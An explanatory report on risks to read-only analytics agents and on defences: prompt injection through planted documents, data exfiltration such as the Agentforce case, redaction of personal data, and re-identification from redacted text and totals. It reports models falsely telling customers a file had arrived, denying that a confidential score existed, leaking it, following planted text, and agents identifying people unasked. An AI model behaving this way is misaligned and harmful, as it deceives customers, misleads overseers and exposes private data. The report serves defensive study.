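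The count of 290 doesn't separate false claims about the records from false claims about actions. In one task, nine models confirmed to a customer that a file had arrived when none had. Other models protected a confidential score by telling the customer that it didn't exist. An analytics agent could make either mistake without write tools.

An answer can also be wrong because the obvious record is wrong. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested read-only agents that only answered questions. When a question or a company document stated every rule needed for the answer, the four strongest models got 22 to 25 of 27 questions right, provided they could run code. The researchers then wrote eight questions whose answers depended on facts that no document stated. In one, a salesperson had entered "timing" as the reason a customer dropped a purchase, but on a recorded call the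 customer blamed an outage. The best agent was right in 18 of 24 attempts on these questions, and four of the six models never got more than 6 of 24 right.

The benchmark's disclosure count applies less directly to analytics agents, because many of the disclosures were messages to customers. Twelve models revealed the renewal risk score to a customer at least once, and seven of them did so every time. An analytics agent replies to an employee, and if its queries run under that employee's permissions, the employee is allowed to see the data. The answer can still expose data to people who lack those permissions if it reaches them through a shared channel, a scheduled report or a forwarded reply. Checking the employee's permissions can't prevent this, because the check doesn't establish who else will read the answer. One of the benchmark's tasks, for example, asks for an update on a patient's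 ticket in a Slack channel that many employees read, so the update must leave out the patient's name, date of birth and record number.

The risk from planted text applies almost unchanged to agents that can only read. In one task, a Confluence page contained the false claim that a customer's open tickets were on hold and should not be counted. Models that followed it reported no open tickets, although the records showed three. This planted text and similar text in Google Drive and SharePoint each misled models in 42 or 43 of 57 runs. These three tasks and the Slack case asked only for information, and together they account for about two-thirds of the 266 cases in which models followed planted text.

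### Indirect prompt injection

A language model reads its developer's instructions, the user's question and the results of its tool calls as one continuous text. Anyone who can write a ticket comment, a chat message or a shared document can therefore try to influence an agent that reads it later. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need to communicate with the agent or have an account on the system that runs it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) attributes this vulnerability to the lack of a reliable boundary between instructions and data in the text the model reads.

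The planted text need not contain an instruction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines an injection as text that is an attempt to influence a decision its source has no right to determine. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item by basing the refund on the order record, which supports $899.99. The buyer's evidence contains a claim for $1,074.99. If the agent pays the larger sum, the buyer has determined the refund without the right to do so. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, the buyer would be the proper source, and a lie would be ordinary misinformation, which the agent could detect only with independent evidence.

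This definition suits analytics better than a rule that the agent should always trust the official record. Sadon and colleagues recommend that an agent follow the record the company relies on and tell the user about any conflict. In one of their tasks, a customer claims in a ticket comment that the company has approved a 20% credit, while the staff's note records that it has not. Following the staff's note gives the right answer. In one of Gruenbaum and colleagues' questions, however, the contract record shows a service credit of zero, but the right answer is 15% because a salesperson promised a credit on a recorded call. An agent that always preferred the official record would get this question wrong. Telling the user about the conflict helps in both cases.

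*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on analytics agents. It reports tests of two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent, in May 2026. Attempts to make the agents take unauthorised actions or reveal protected data mostly failed, with success rates for each type of attack between 0% and 4% on Databricks and between 0% and 24% on BigQuery. Planting evidence to produce a wrong answer succeeded much more often, at rates of 80% to 88% for two types of attack. The BigQuery tests gave the agent the planted evidence as plain text, so they measure how readily the agent believed the evidence, not how often it would encounter it.

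Changing the model helped in some cases. Wang and colleagues ran the same attacks on DB-GPT, an open-source analytics agent, with four different models. One of the two types of attack succeeded 52% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 8% to 12% of the time with the other models. The other type succeeded 28% to 44% of the time across all four.

### How a read-only agent can leak data

Attackers can also use planted text to steal data through an agent. Willison (2025), a software developer, uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Someone who controls some of the untrusted content can then try to make the agent read private data and pass it on, even if the agent has no permission to change records.

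An agent can send data out through an email tool or a web request, because the request itself can carry information to the server that receives it. *ROPE* classifies any tool that sends data out as state-changing, so an agent limited to read-only tools under this stricter definition has no such tool. A read-only database account does not give the same assurance, because it restricts what the agent can do to the database but does not affect the agent's other connections.

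A company can assemble the dangerous combination without noticing. According to the March 2026 review by Model Context Protocol, the risk of an email-search tool depends on which other tools are available in the same session. An analytics agent that reads call transcripts already has private data and text from outsiders. Adding a web-search tool could supply the third element, a way to send data out, even if both tools are correctly labelled read-only.

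*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that an outsider could get customer records, including company names and deal sizes, out of Salesforce's Agentforce assistant without an account and without any employee clicking on anything. Salesforce already had a control meant to stop data leaving through links, but researchers at the security company Zenity found a way around it. They reported the problem in June 2026, Salesforce fixed it on 18 August, and Zenity disclosed it publicly in September. According to Zenity, an attacker could have requested any data that the agent's query tool could reach, so the agent's read access set the limit on the damage.

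Similar flaws have appeared in other products. Microsoft fixed one in its 365 Copilot assistant in 2025, and *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more in the same product on 3 December 2026.

### Defences and their measured effects

As a defence, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends restricting the agent's sources and removing access to sensitive data that its task doesn't require. To answer the question about Seattle's handling time, the agent needs a list of teams and one endpoint that returns numbers. If it reads no comments, messages or documents, an attacker has far fewer places to plant text. But it then can't answer questions like the one about the cancelled purchase, where the truth was in a recorded call.

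Another defense is to block the routes by which data can leave. In Model Context Protocol's review, any guarantee against leaks comes from network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. The interface that displays the answer also needs restrictions, since links and images in an answer can connect to outside servers. The Agentforce case shows that a filter on links can fail, so it is safer to display no outside links or images. These measures limit theft but do nothing about a wrong figure in the answer.

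Developers also try to separate data from instructions. The simplest methods change the prompt, for example by marking tool results as data or reminding the model of its task. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested such methods on agents that manage computer networks. Without a defence, planted text led to unsafe actions in 82.5% of runs. Three prompt-based methods reduced this to between 18% and 26%. A check in ordinary code, which required trusted evidence of authorisation, allowed no unsafe actions in the tests, but this result holds only if attackers cannot forge that evidence.

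More elaborate defences can make an agent much less useful. CaMeL tracks where each value came from and restricts what the agent may do with it. In tests by *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), it reduced the success rate of attacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent's utility score, which measures how well it did its tasks, was only 27.5%. Two other defences, DeBERTa and PromptArmor, both reduced the success rate of attacks to 7.5%, with utility scores of 40% and 90% respectively. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, so there were probably about 40 test cases, and small differences between the defences mean little.

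Most of these tests measure whether planted text makes an agent do something it shouldn't. Zhang and colleagues' results are more relevant to analytics because their attacks corrupt the task the agent is already doing. They ran 90 cases with five models, the newest from early 2026. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time. A policy that restricted the agent's tool calls lowered this only to 15.4%, because the agent was calling the right tools with wrong values. A filter that detects and removes planted text cut the success rate of attacks on the agent's objective to 2.4%. Text that misinterprets a figure or misstates the current facts often doesn't look like an instruction, and the filter was less effective against it (9.5% and 12.1% respectively).

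*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its defence on the principle that outside content may supply values to an agent but may not change the agent's objective. This can stop planted text from redirecting a payment to another account. In analytics, however, the answer consists of such values, so planted text can make it wrong without changing the objective. For example, an agent that reports no open tickets because of a planted page may have made only permitted calls.

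A low success rate in any of these tests also doesn't show that a defence would hold against an attacker who had studied it. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks tailored to eight defences broke all eight, with success rates above 50%.

When a plant gets through, a log of everything the agent read can help someone find it. Sadon and colleagues' gateway identified which plants each model had seen by searching its tool results for text unique to each plant. A company investigating a wrong answer wouldn't know what text to search for. But if the log includes the contents of the Confluence page, an auditor who finds three open tickets in Zendesk can work out why the agent reported none.

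## Removing names and other identifiers before the model sees the data

To answer the question about Seattle, the agent needs only the number of calls and the total handling time, not the name of anyone who made or took a call. But if the manager asks why handling time rose, the agent may have to read individual calls and the comments workers typed afterwards, which contain names, phone numbers and sometimes many other personal details.

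The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A handling time of 510 seconds is therefore personal data if the company can work out who took the call. American writers more often use "personally identifiable information" (PII), which has no single definition. Software that removes PII mostly looks for direct identifiers, such as a name, email address or staff number, which identify a person on their own. It often leaves in quasi-identifiers, such as age, postcode or job title, which identify a person only in combination.

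HIPAA, the US health privacy law, offers a concrete list. Under its "Safe Harbor" method, an organisation must remove 18 kinds of identifier:

- names, places smaller than a state, and dates more exact than a year (with ages over 89)
- phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and licence or certificate numbers
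- vehicle and device identifiers
- fingerprints and other biometric data, and full-face photographs
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. HIPAA covers only health information, but its list of identifiers is a useful checklist for other data. Following it strictly would limit analysis. If the wrapper removed the day and month from every phone record, the agent could no longer separate October's calls from September's.

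### Five ways to treat one call

The table shows an invented phone record and five ways of treating it.

| Treatment | Caller | Worker | Start | Handling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Helen Brown, 206-555-0148 | May Jordan, 48213 | 14 October 2026, 16:32 | 510 seconds |
| Dropping fields | – | – | 14 October 2026, 16:32 | 510 seconds |
| Masking | [NAME], ***-***-0148 | [NAME], ***** | 14 October 2026, 16:32 | 510 seconds |
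| Pseudonymisation | C-72 | W-19 | 14 October 2026, 16:32 | 510 seconds |
| Generalising | Washington State | Seattle phone team | October 2026 | 8 to 10 minutes |
| Totals only | – | – | October 2026 | 1,935,000 seconds over 4,500 calls |

Dropping a field is the most reliable treatment, because no software has to recognise anything in it. Masking shows that a value existed and may leave part of it visible. ServiceNow, which sells business software, also lists replacing values with a static placeholder, such as 000-000-0000 for every phone number. This can mislead an agent, which would count all the callers as one. Pseudonymisation replaces a person's identifier with a code, so the agent can still see that W-19 took 300 calls, but someone holding the key can reverse or link the code. Generalising makes a value less precise. Returning only totals removes the individual rows, although a total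 for a team of one still describes one person.

Suppose the record also has a comment, "Helen says ring her husband Will". The wrapper can drop the whole comment, but it has to find the names before it can mask or pseudonymise them.

### Where redaction can sit, and whom it protects

A company can remove identifiers at five points, and each protects the people in the data from someone different.

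| Point | Who no longer receives the data | Who may still receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Source query | Everyone further along | Administrators of the database |
| Wrapper, on the way to the model | The company that runs the model | The asker, if the interface shows the original table; readers of an unredacted log |
| Arguments of outgoing calls | The operator of the outside tool | The company that runs the model |
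| Answer | The asker and anyone the answer reaches | The company that runs the model |
| Log | People who read the log | The company that runs the model, and the asker |

Removing identifiers in the source query protects the most people, and the Seattle endpoint does this by returning only totals. Removing them at a later point is for data that someone along the way needs.

Removing identifiers from the log is easy to confuse with removing them from the request to the model. Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction*, the documentation of a monitoring product, describes a layer for each. Code inside the application can remove passwords and email addresses before it exports a record of the exchange, which hides them from readers of the log. Guards can remove matching text from a request before it goes to the model, which hides that text from the vendor. A company that turned on only the first layer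 would still send the original text to the vendor. Neither layer scans the model's replies. The first also leaves users' messages unchanged by default, so if a manager types "How did May Jordan do in October?", the name goes into the log.

A company that uses a cloud service to redact personal data must trust another vendor with the original text. *SurrogateShield* (2026) points out that cloud services for detecting personal data, such as AWS Comprehend and Google Cloud DLP, require the company to send them the text.

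The DataBrain agent asks the user for permission to send data to the model, but doesn't filter that data. *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses an OpenAI model to build dashboards from a company's data platform. Because query results may enter the text the model reads, the user must set an option acknowledging that company data may go to the model each time they start or resume a run on real data. The software also keeps the platform's credentials out of the model's process and requires the user to approve each query before it runs. Any change to the query, even to a date, requires a new approval.

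This makes the transfer deliberate, but it doesn't remove names from the results. Wu and colleagues state that the option records the user's decision and does not grant the company's permission. For example, an analyst who is allowed to read a table of customers may not be allowed to send it to OpenAI.

### Allow-lists and block-lists

The simplest rules keep or remove whole fields. The wrapper can use an allow-list, which passes only the listed fields to the model, or a block-list, which removes the listed fields and passes the rest.

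If the phone system gains a new column, callback_number, an allow-list keeps it from the model until someone approves it. The allow-list fails closed, meaning that a mistake or an omission blocks data. A block-list fails open, so customers' numbers start reaching the model on the day the column appears, and nobody may notice because the answers look the same as before. An allow-list's failures are easier to spot, since users complain when the agent can't find something. However, someone has to review each useful new field before the agent can use it.

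Even a well-maintained allow-list lets through everything that workers type in the comments field once somebody approves that field.

### Splunk's privacy tiers

Splunk's *Privacy Tiers* documents both approaches in an assistant that answers questions about system logs. In Tier 1, the default, the model receives only the number of rows and the search time, such as "Returned 47 rows in 320ms." In Tier 2, which an administrator must turn on, it also receives a summary of each column: the number of distinct values, the most common values and their counts, and the minimum, maximum, average and sum of numeric columns. It never receives whole rows. A planned Tier 0 would run the model on the company's own machines.

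Splunk explains that the user sees the real results in a separate part of the screen. The tiers therefore protect people in the data from the model's vendor, but not from the user. They also affect accuracy. In Tier 1, the model could not work out the Seattle average, but it also could not misquote a figure it had never received. Tier 2 would give it the sum and the number of rows, which is enough to calculate the average of 430 seconds.

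Tier 2 also applies the block-list. If a column's name matches a known pattern, such as email, username, account or an IP address, software replaces the values with tags. A column of customers' names headed "caller" matches none of the patterns that Splunk lists, so its most common values would probably reach the vendor. Numeric summaries can also leak identifiers, since the minimum and maximum of a column of staff numbers are the staff numbers of two people.

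Splunk's *AI Assistant*, the guide for engineers, describes a compile-time check that makes sure search results are summarized before they go to the vendor. The code labels every search result "Hidden", and messages to the vendor accept only data labelled "Visible", so the program won't build if a programmer accidentally puts a raw result into a message. Programmers are meant to use a function that applies the current tier's summary and then changes the label.

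This protects well against carelessness, and it works before the software runs. But the compiler doesn't check what the summary contains, so a function that returned every row labelled as a summary would pass. Splunk says that getting around the barrier would require changing the labelling code. However, the published code also provides one function that removes the first label and another that adds the second, and a programmer could combine them.

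The audit log records the user and the number of values replaced for each Tier 2 message, and which administrator switched the tier on. A count of zero for a table of customers would be suspicious, but an auditor can't tell from a count of 23 whether the rules missed a 24th value. None of this has been proven in practice yet, because version 0.0.5 shipped with the connection to the model disabled, pending an internal review.

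### Finding names in free text

In comments and call transcripts, software has to find identifiers before it can remove them. The oldest method is pattern matching. A rule that matches three digits, then two, then four will find a US social security number written in the usual way, but no pattern describes all names. A trained detector has learned from labelled examples to recognize names, addresses and other identifiers from the words around them. A general language model can do the same job from written instructions.

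Recall is the share of real identifiers that a tool finds, and the identifiers it misses reach the model. Precision is the share of the tool's findings that are real identifiers. When precision is low, the tool also removes useful data.

*Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) compared the methods on 100 tidy invented messages and 560 messy ones with missing punctuation, abbreviations, typos or mixed languages. The methods included Presidio, Microsoft's free tool, which combines patterns with a trained name detector, and Qwen2.5-3B, a small general language model from 2024.

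| Identifier | Presidio's recall, tidy text | Presidio's recall, messy text | Qwen's recall, tidy text | Qwen's recall, messy text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 97% | 95% | 73% | 78% |
| Places | 73% | 46% | 94% | 47% |
| Email addresses | 100% | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| Phone numbers | 80% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Card numbers | 90% | 70% | 100% | 54% |

Neither tool was better throughout, which is a reason to run several together. Qwen often labelled card numbers as social security numbers, which counts as a miss here but might not matter if the wrapper removes both. In 14 of the messy messages its output was unreadable, so it found nothing. Real redaction would do somewhat worse than these scores, because the scoring accepted any overlap with the right text and gave a tool full credit for finding half an address.

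Larger models do better on the harder cases. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages. On the most sensitive details, such as religion, health and dates of birth, Presidio's recall was 7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 77%. On partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last digits of a number, the figures were 2% and 84%.

Scores from different studies aren't directly comparable. Presidio's recall was 75% on maths tutoring sessions, 91% on US medical notes and 13% in *PIIBench* (2026), which required the exact boundaries and type of each identifier. Scores also vary because researchers disagree about what counts as an identifier. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, note that some datasets count the last four digits of a card number, or a business's phone number, and others don't.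 When they relabelled one well-known dataset under their own definitions, 59% to 86% of the identifiers in five categories no longer counted, mostly because nothing in the text showed what the number was.

A detector's accuracy depends on the kind of text, so a company should test a detector on its own text. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a free detector small enough to run on a laptop. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports recall of 98% and precision of 97% on a standard dataset with corrected labels. On a dataset of legal and medical questions, recall fell to 80% and precision to 41%. Precision was so low partly because that dataset counts only details about the person asking. After further training on a tenth of that dataset's training examples, both reached 96%. OpenAI describes the filter as an aid to reducing data and "not an anonymization,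 compliance, or a safety guarantee".

Some call transcripts spell out the phone numbers that people read aloud. When de Bourcy and colleagues wrote digits as words, recall fell to 67%. The filter found 92% of phone numbers when words such as "my home number is" came first, 57% when they came afterwards and 32% when the number stood alone. A caller who answers "What's your number?" with only digits is close to the last case, particularly if the wrapper scans each turn separately. *DialogPII* (2026) reports better results for a detector trained on invented transcripts in 11 languages. It scored above 90 out of 100 in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian on a lenient measure that combines precision and recall.

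### Names that detectors miss

Detectors don't protect everyone equally. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on English medical notes with typical American names, addresses and phone numbers, then tested them on English notes with identifiers from other cultures. The recall of BERT, a small language model suited to labelling words, fell from 99% to 83% for French identifiers, 80% for Mandarin and Hindi, 77% for Spanish and 75% for Bengali. A support team using such a detector would expose a Bengali customer's details far more often than an American customer's.

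More varied training fixed nearly all of this. When BERT was trained on all five cultures, its recall was above 99% for each, and it stayed above 98% for a culture left out of the training. Llama 70B, a much larger model, had a recall of 95% to 97% without such training, but it also removed many harmless words and processed 10 words a second, compared with BERT's 2,048.

Some names are hard to detect because they are also ordinary words. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) gives May, Jordan and Brown as examples. The sentence "May had the longest calls" could be about a worker or a month.

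A company has an advantage over the makers of general detectors because it already has lists of its staff and customers. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) tested giving detectors the known names of patients and carers. Recall rose by 5.2 percentage points for the detector that gained most and by 4.1 for Privacy Filter, but barely changed for others. These lists can miss other people mentioned in the data, such as an employee's husband. Some names are also ordinary words, and a wrapper that removed every "will" to hide the name Will would garble the text.

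Low precision is a particular problem in analytics because the data contain so many numbers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that about three-quarters of what Presidio flagged in the maths tutoring sessions was harmless, largely because it misclassified numbers in the lessons as identifiers. If a detector masked 1,935,000 as an account number, the agent could not calculate the average. It makes sense to run detectors only on text fields and to protect numeric columns with field rules.

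### From one identifier to a whole record

A recall of 95% sounds high, but an agent that investigates a rise in handling time might read 40 comments with one name in each. If the detector finds each name with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that it finds all of them is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13, or 13%.

A name detector with 95% recall misses an average of 2 names out of 40. It would need recall of about 99.87%, or one miss in 780 names, to have a 95% chance of removing all 40.

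Misses are not really independent, because a detector that fails on an unusual surname will probably fail each time the name appears. More than 13% of such batches would then contain no leaks, but the others would contain more, and the same people would be exposed repeatedly.

In real documents too, a tool can find most names and still leave at least one in most records. California requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from police reports without names or mentions of race. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) tested redaction tools on 1,067 real reports. At least one name remained in 71.3% of the reports after Presidio and in 66.6% after Privacy Filter. These rates are compatible with high recall for single names, because a tool that found 95% of names would leave at least one in about 71% of reports if each report contained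 24 mentions.

Their own tool, which gives GPT-4.1 detailed instructions, left a name in 2.1% of the reports. An earlier version left one in 11.1%, and they improved it by studying its mistakes on these same reports, so the later figure may slightly overstate how well the tool works. Companies that want the most thorough tool would also have to send every name to a commercial language model, which a wrapper is often meant to prevent.

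Simple bugs can matter as much as the choice of method. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) tested a CV-sorting tool already in use on 300 CVs in which the location of every identifier was known. The tool removed every email address and 87.9% of phone numbers. At first, a bug made it miss the whole name of anyone who wrote a middle initial. After the bug was fixed, it removed 96.6% of surnames.

### Data the agent sends out

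An agent also passes on data in the arguments of its tool calls. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, give the example of a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the weather service the hospital's name and street address, although the city would be enough. A detector of direct identifiers would not flag the hospital's name, but the service's operator can guess from it that the user has cancer.

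Li and Xu gave 20 everyday requests to three models from 2024. Between 81% and 88% of their tool calls contained sensitive data that the tool didn't need. Instructions to share as little as possible reduced the share to 36% for GPT-4o, 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 76% for Llama 3.3. Newer models may send less unneeded data.

ToolMinimize is a program that checks each call after the model has written it and before it leaves. It finds sensitive items, scores them, decides which ones the tool needs, and rewrites the rest by deleting them, making them coarser, shortening them or substituting harmless values. The score, or privacy cost, is a sum over all the sensitive items in the call:

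privacy cost = Σ (S × E × N)

S is the sensitivity of the item, from 1 to 4. E is its exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1.0 for an outside company with no data-protection contract. N is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does. In the weather example, the hospital's name scores 4 and the street address and postcode score 3 each, so the call's total is 10. After ToolMinimize changes the location to "New York, NY", the total is 0.

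On 307 calls written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3, ToolMinimize cut the privacy cost by 81% to 92%, and every rewritten call was still valid. However, when Li and Xu ran 20 tasks to the end on mock services, only 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map requests that failed because the tool had removed a necessary address. The percentages also overstate the protection, because the score includes only the items the tool detects. Its patterns find 43.5% of direct identifiers, or 73.9% with an added name detector, and the tool sends the rest unchanged.

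Personal data is easier to protect when an analytics agent calls only its own company's endpoints. The Seattle call contains a group number, two dates and a time zone, and a wrapper that accepts only those types of value can't pass on a diagnosis. The risk comes from free-text inputs, such as a search box, and from third-party tools.

### What redaction costs the analysis

Redaction can make some questions impossible to answer. Suppose the manager wants to know whether customers with long calls gave lower survey scores. The phone system and the survey system both identify customers by email address, so the agent has to join their tables on that column. If the wrapper has masked the addresses in both, the agent can't match the rows. The database can do the join before redaction and return the matched rows without the addresses. This is easy if the agent writes SQL, because the model can use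 the email column in a query without receiving any addresses. If the agent can only call endpoints, it needs an existing endpoint that does the join.

Redaction can also produce wrong answers. Suppose two workers are both called Maria Lopez and each took 320 calls. If the wrapper derives its codes from names, both get the same code, and the agent reports one worker with 640 calls. The opposite error gives one person two codes, for example when a customer appears as Michael in one comment and Mike in the next. Codes based on staff or customer numbers avoid both errors in tables, but comments rarely contain such numbers.

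Other questions are about specific people, such as which workers need more training. The model can answer with a code such as W-19, and the interface can then show the name May Jordan if the user is allowed to see it. To support this, the wrapper must be able to match the code to the person. Grafana's guards cannot reverse their redactions, and its documentation tells customers who need the original values to redact in a separate layer that can restore them.

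Consistent pseudonyms solve much of this. The wrapper gives each person the same code wherever they appear, which it either looks up in a table or calculates from the staff number and a secret key. The agent can then join tables, count distinct people and follow one worker from month to month without receiving a name. Walia and colleagues' tool does this for text by keeping a list of the people it has replaced, so the same person is "[Victim 3]" in every document of a case.

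This makes the data less secure. Anyone who obtains the table or the key can reverse every code. Even without either, the vendor can collect everything about W-19 in one place, which may be enough to work out who W-19 is, and the law may still treat the data as personal. Codes calculated without a key are even less secure. Splunk's tags are seven-character codes calculated from the values, and its guide mentions no key. If there is none, anyone with a staff list could calculate the tag for each name and compare it with the tags in the data. The tags also allow only about 268 million combinations, so among 10,000 customers there is roughly a 17% chance that at least two share a tag and are treated as the same customer.

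The company can limit what the vendor collects by issuing new codes for every conversation. But then W-19 in November and W-19 in December may be different people, so the agent can't compare the same person across the two months. An auditor who repeats the November calls in the spring will also get different codes, unless the company has kept the old table. That table contains names, so the company has to protect it too.

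## What can still be learned about individuals from redacted data and totals

Data can still identify people after direct identifiers are removed. Suppose the wrapper replaces May Jordan's name with W-19 in every phone record but leaves the shift and the language of each call. If Jordan is the only person on the Seattle team who works nights and takes calls in Korean, anyone who knows the team can recognise W-19 as Jordan and see Jordan's handling times. Fields such as shift and language, which can identify a person in combination, are called quasi-identifiers.

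In the best-known measurement, from 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated that postcode, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of people in the United States. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites it alongside later work that identified people from film ratings and card payments.

One response is to make the dataset k-anonymous, which means that every record has the same combination of quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining k-anonymity*). To reach k = 5, the company could merge shifts and languages into broader groups until at least five workers fitted each combination. Nobody could then tell which of the five rows was May Jordan's. But if all five had an average handling time above eight minutes, a reader would still learn that May Jordan's was above eight minutes.

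The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) give the example of a line manager who sees only how many team members chose each score in a survey about the company's culture. If the whole team took part and nobody gave a score above 3 out of 5, the manager knows that every member is critical of the culture.

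Under these guidelines, identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without learning their name. Data count as anonymous when the chance of identifying someone is insignificant in practice, and that chance depends on who has the data. The night supervisor, for example, might be able to tell who W-19 is from records that would be anonymous to a stranger.

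### Identifying people from redacted text

A company can list the table columns that might identify someone, but any phrase in a comment or transcript might do so. Wen and Li built AgentDoxx to measure how often language-model agents can identify the speaker of a redacted interview. They started with 822 real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to public pages about their work. A language model used facts from those pages to write an invented interview with each person, and reviewers removed the direct identifiers. For example, they removed a company's name if the speaker had founded it, but could keep it if the speaker was an employee.

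Wen and Li then told 15 model configurations, 11 with web search and 4 without, to identify the speakers. The search tool left out results from the Reddit forum where the speakers had introduced themselves. The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Without search, three models with downloadable weights named the right person in 15% to 28%, using only what they had learned in training. In the six strongest configurations with search, 89% to 97% of the names that the model marked as high-confidence were right, so someone using such an agent could use its confidence ratings to discard most of its bad guesses.

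Masking names and other listed entities helped only a little. Wen and Li tested this on 143 interviews whose speakers had already been identified by at least one configuration. After they ran Presidio, a free redaction tool, the average identification rate fell from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one configuration still identified 85.3% of the speakers. A job description, a project and a span of years can together identify one person without containing anything that Presidio is designed to detect. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced the average rate to 34.2%, but an analytics agent that read the altered text would report false facts.

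An instruction not to identify anyone reduced average success to 21.6%, the lowest figure, but in 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the name had already appeared in the agent's search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro never named the speaker under this instruction, yet its search results contained the right name for 62% of the interviews. A log of such an agent's tool results would contain names that its answers omit.

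These success rates don't apply to the general public, because everyone in the study had published details about themselves. Wen and Li also searched for matches to 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published in redacted form. They verified 43 (3.4%), although they had no list of the true identities to check against. A customer who phones the Seattle team probably has less personal information on the web than a film director. But colleagues often know far more about an employee than anyone could find on the web, and an agent could use the staff directory to identify people much as it would use a search engine.

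The agent may identify people without being asked to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents sometimes linked records to individuals during harmless tasks, and did so more often when asked. One test used film ratings that Netflix had released without names, with very little information about each person. The agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method.

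Rewriting the revealing passages can preserve more of a text than deleting them. The method in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) first chooses which details to hide and then reconstructs the text around them. It kept 72% to 76% of the useful content, and agents identified fewer people than with any other tested method that did not use differential privacy (explained below). Losing about a quarter of the useful content is still a large loss if the manager wants to know why calls are taking longer.

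### Why totals are not enough

A company might decide to give the agent no individual records at all, only totals and averages. Suppose a manager asks for the average pay of an eight-person team and gets 61,000. One person leaves, the manager asks again, and the remaining seven average 60,000. If nobody else's pay changed, the person who left earned

8 × 61,000 − 7 × 60,000 = 488,000 − 420,000 = 68,000.

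Subtracting one total from another in this way is called differencing. A rule requiring every answer to cover at least five people would have allowed both averages.

This can happen unintentionally. The manager might ask why average pay fell, and the agent would correctly explain that someone on 68,000 had left. The company can check the limited set of totals in a fixed monthly report in advance, but an agent lets each user choose the groups, dates and exclusions, and it may run several queries to answer one question. The EDPB warns that people can work out individual records from query systems as well as from published statistics, and it expects AI agents to make identification cheaper and faster.

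The two figures can also come from different places. In the EDPB's example, a company publishes the total annual pay of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that five of the six engineers form a team costing €480,000. Anyone who has both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. An analytics agent could combine two such figures from a saved result and a new query, or two managers could compare the answers it gave them.

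A wrapper that checks each query separately can't detect when two averages together reveal someone's pay, because neither average reveals it alone. The wrapper would need a history of what each user has already learned, and the company has to build that history itself because the Model Context Protocol has no sessions.

### Refusing some queries

With a minimum group size, the wrapper withholds any figure that covers fewer than, say, five people. The rule has to count people rather than rows, because W-19's 300 calls exceed a minimum of five rows but their average describes one worker.

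Readers can also recover hidden figures by subtraction. Suppose a department of 20 has teams of nine, eight and three, and the agent hides the total pay of the smallest team. If it reports the totals for the department and the two larger teams, anyone can calculate the missing one. To prevent this, the wrapper would have to hide a second team's total as well.

A query-overlap check compares the people covered by a new query with those in each earlier answer. It rejects the query if the two groups differ by only a few people, which would have blocked the second pay average. But three or more answers can still reveal one person's pay. In a department of 21 people, made up of a director and two teams of ten, the department's total pay minus the two teams' totals equals the director's pay. Every group has at least ten people, and any two groups differ by at least 11, so each query passes.

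Software can go further and use linear algebra to test whether all the totals released so far together determine anyone's exact value. Even this test can't account for facts the user learned elsewhere, such as a colleague's salary. Overlap checks also obstruct ordinary work. If one person joins or leaves a team every month, the manager could never see two consecutive monthly averages. The refusal itself also reveals that the two groups are nearly the same.

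### Rounding and differential privacy

Rounding leaves every question answerable but makes the answers less exact. If the agent rounds both pay averages to the nearest 1,000, the first could be anywhere from 60,500 to 61,500 and the second from 59,500 to 60,500. The leaver's pay could then be anywhere from

8 × 60,500 − 7 × 60,500 = 60,500

to

8 × 61,500 − 7 × 59,500 = 75,500.

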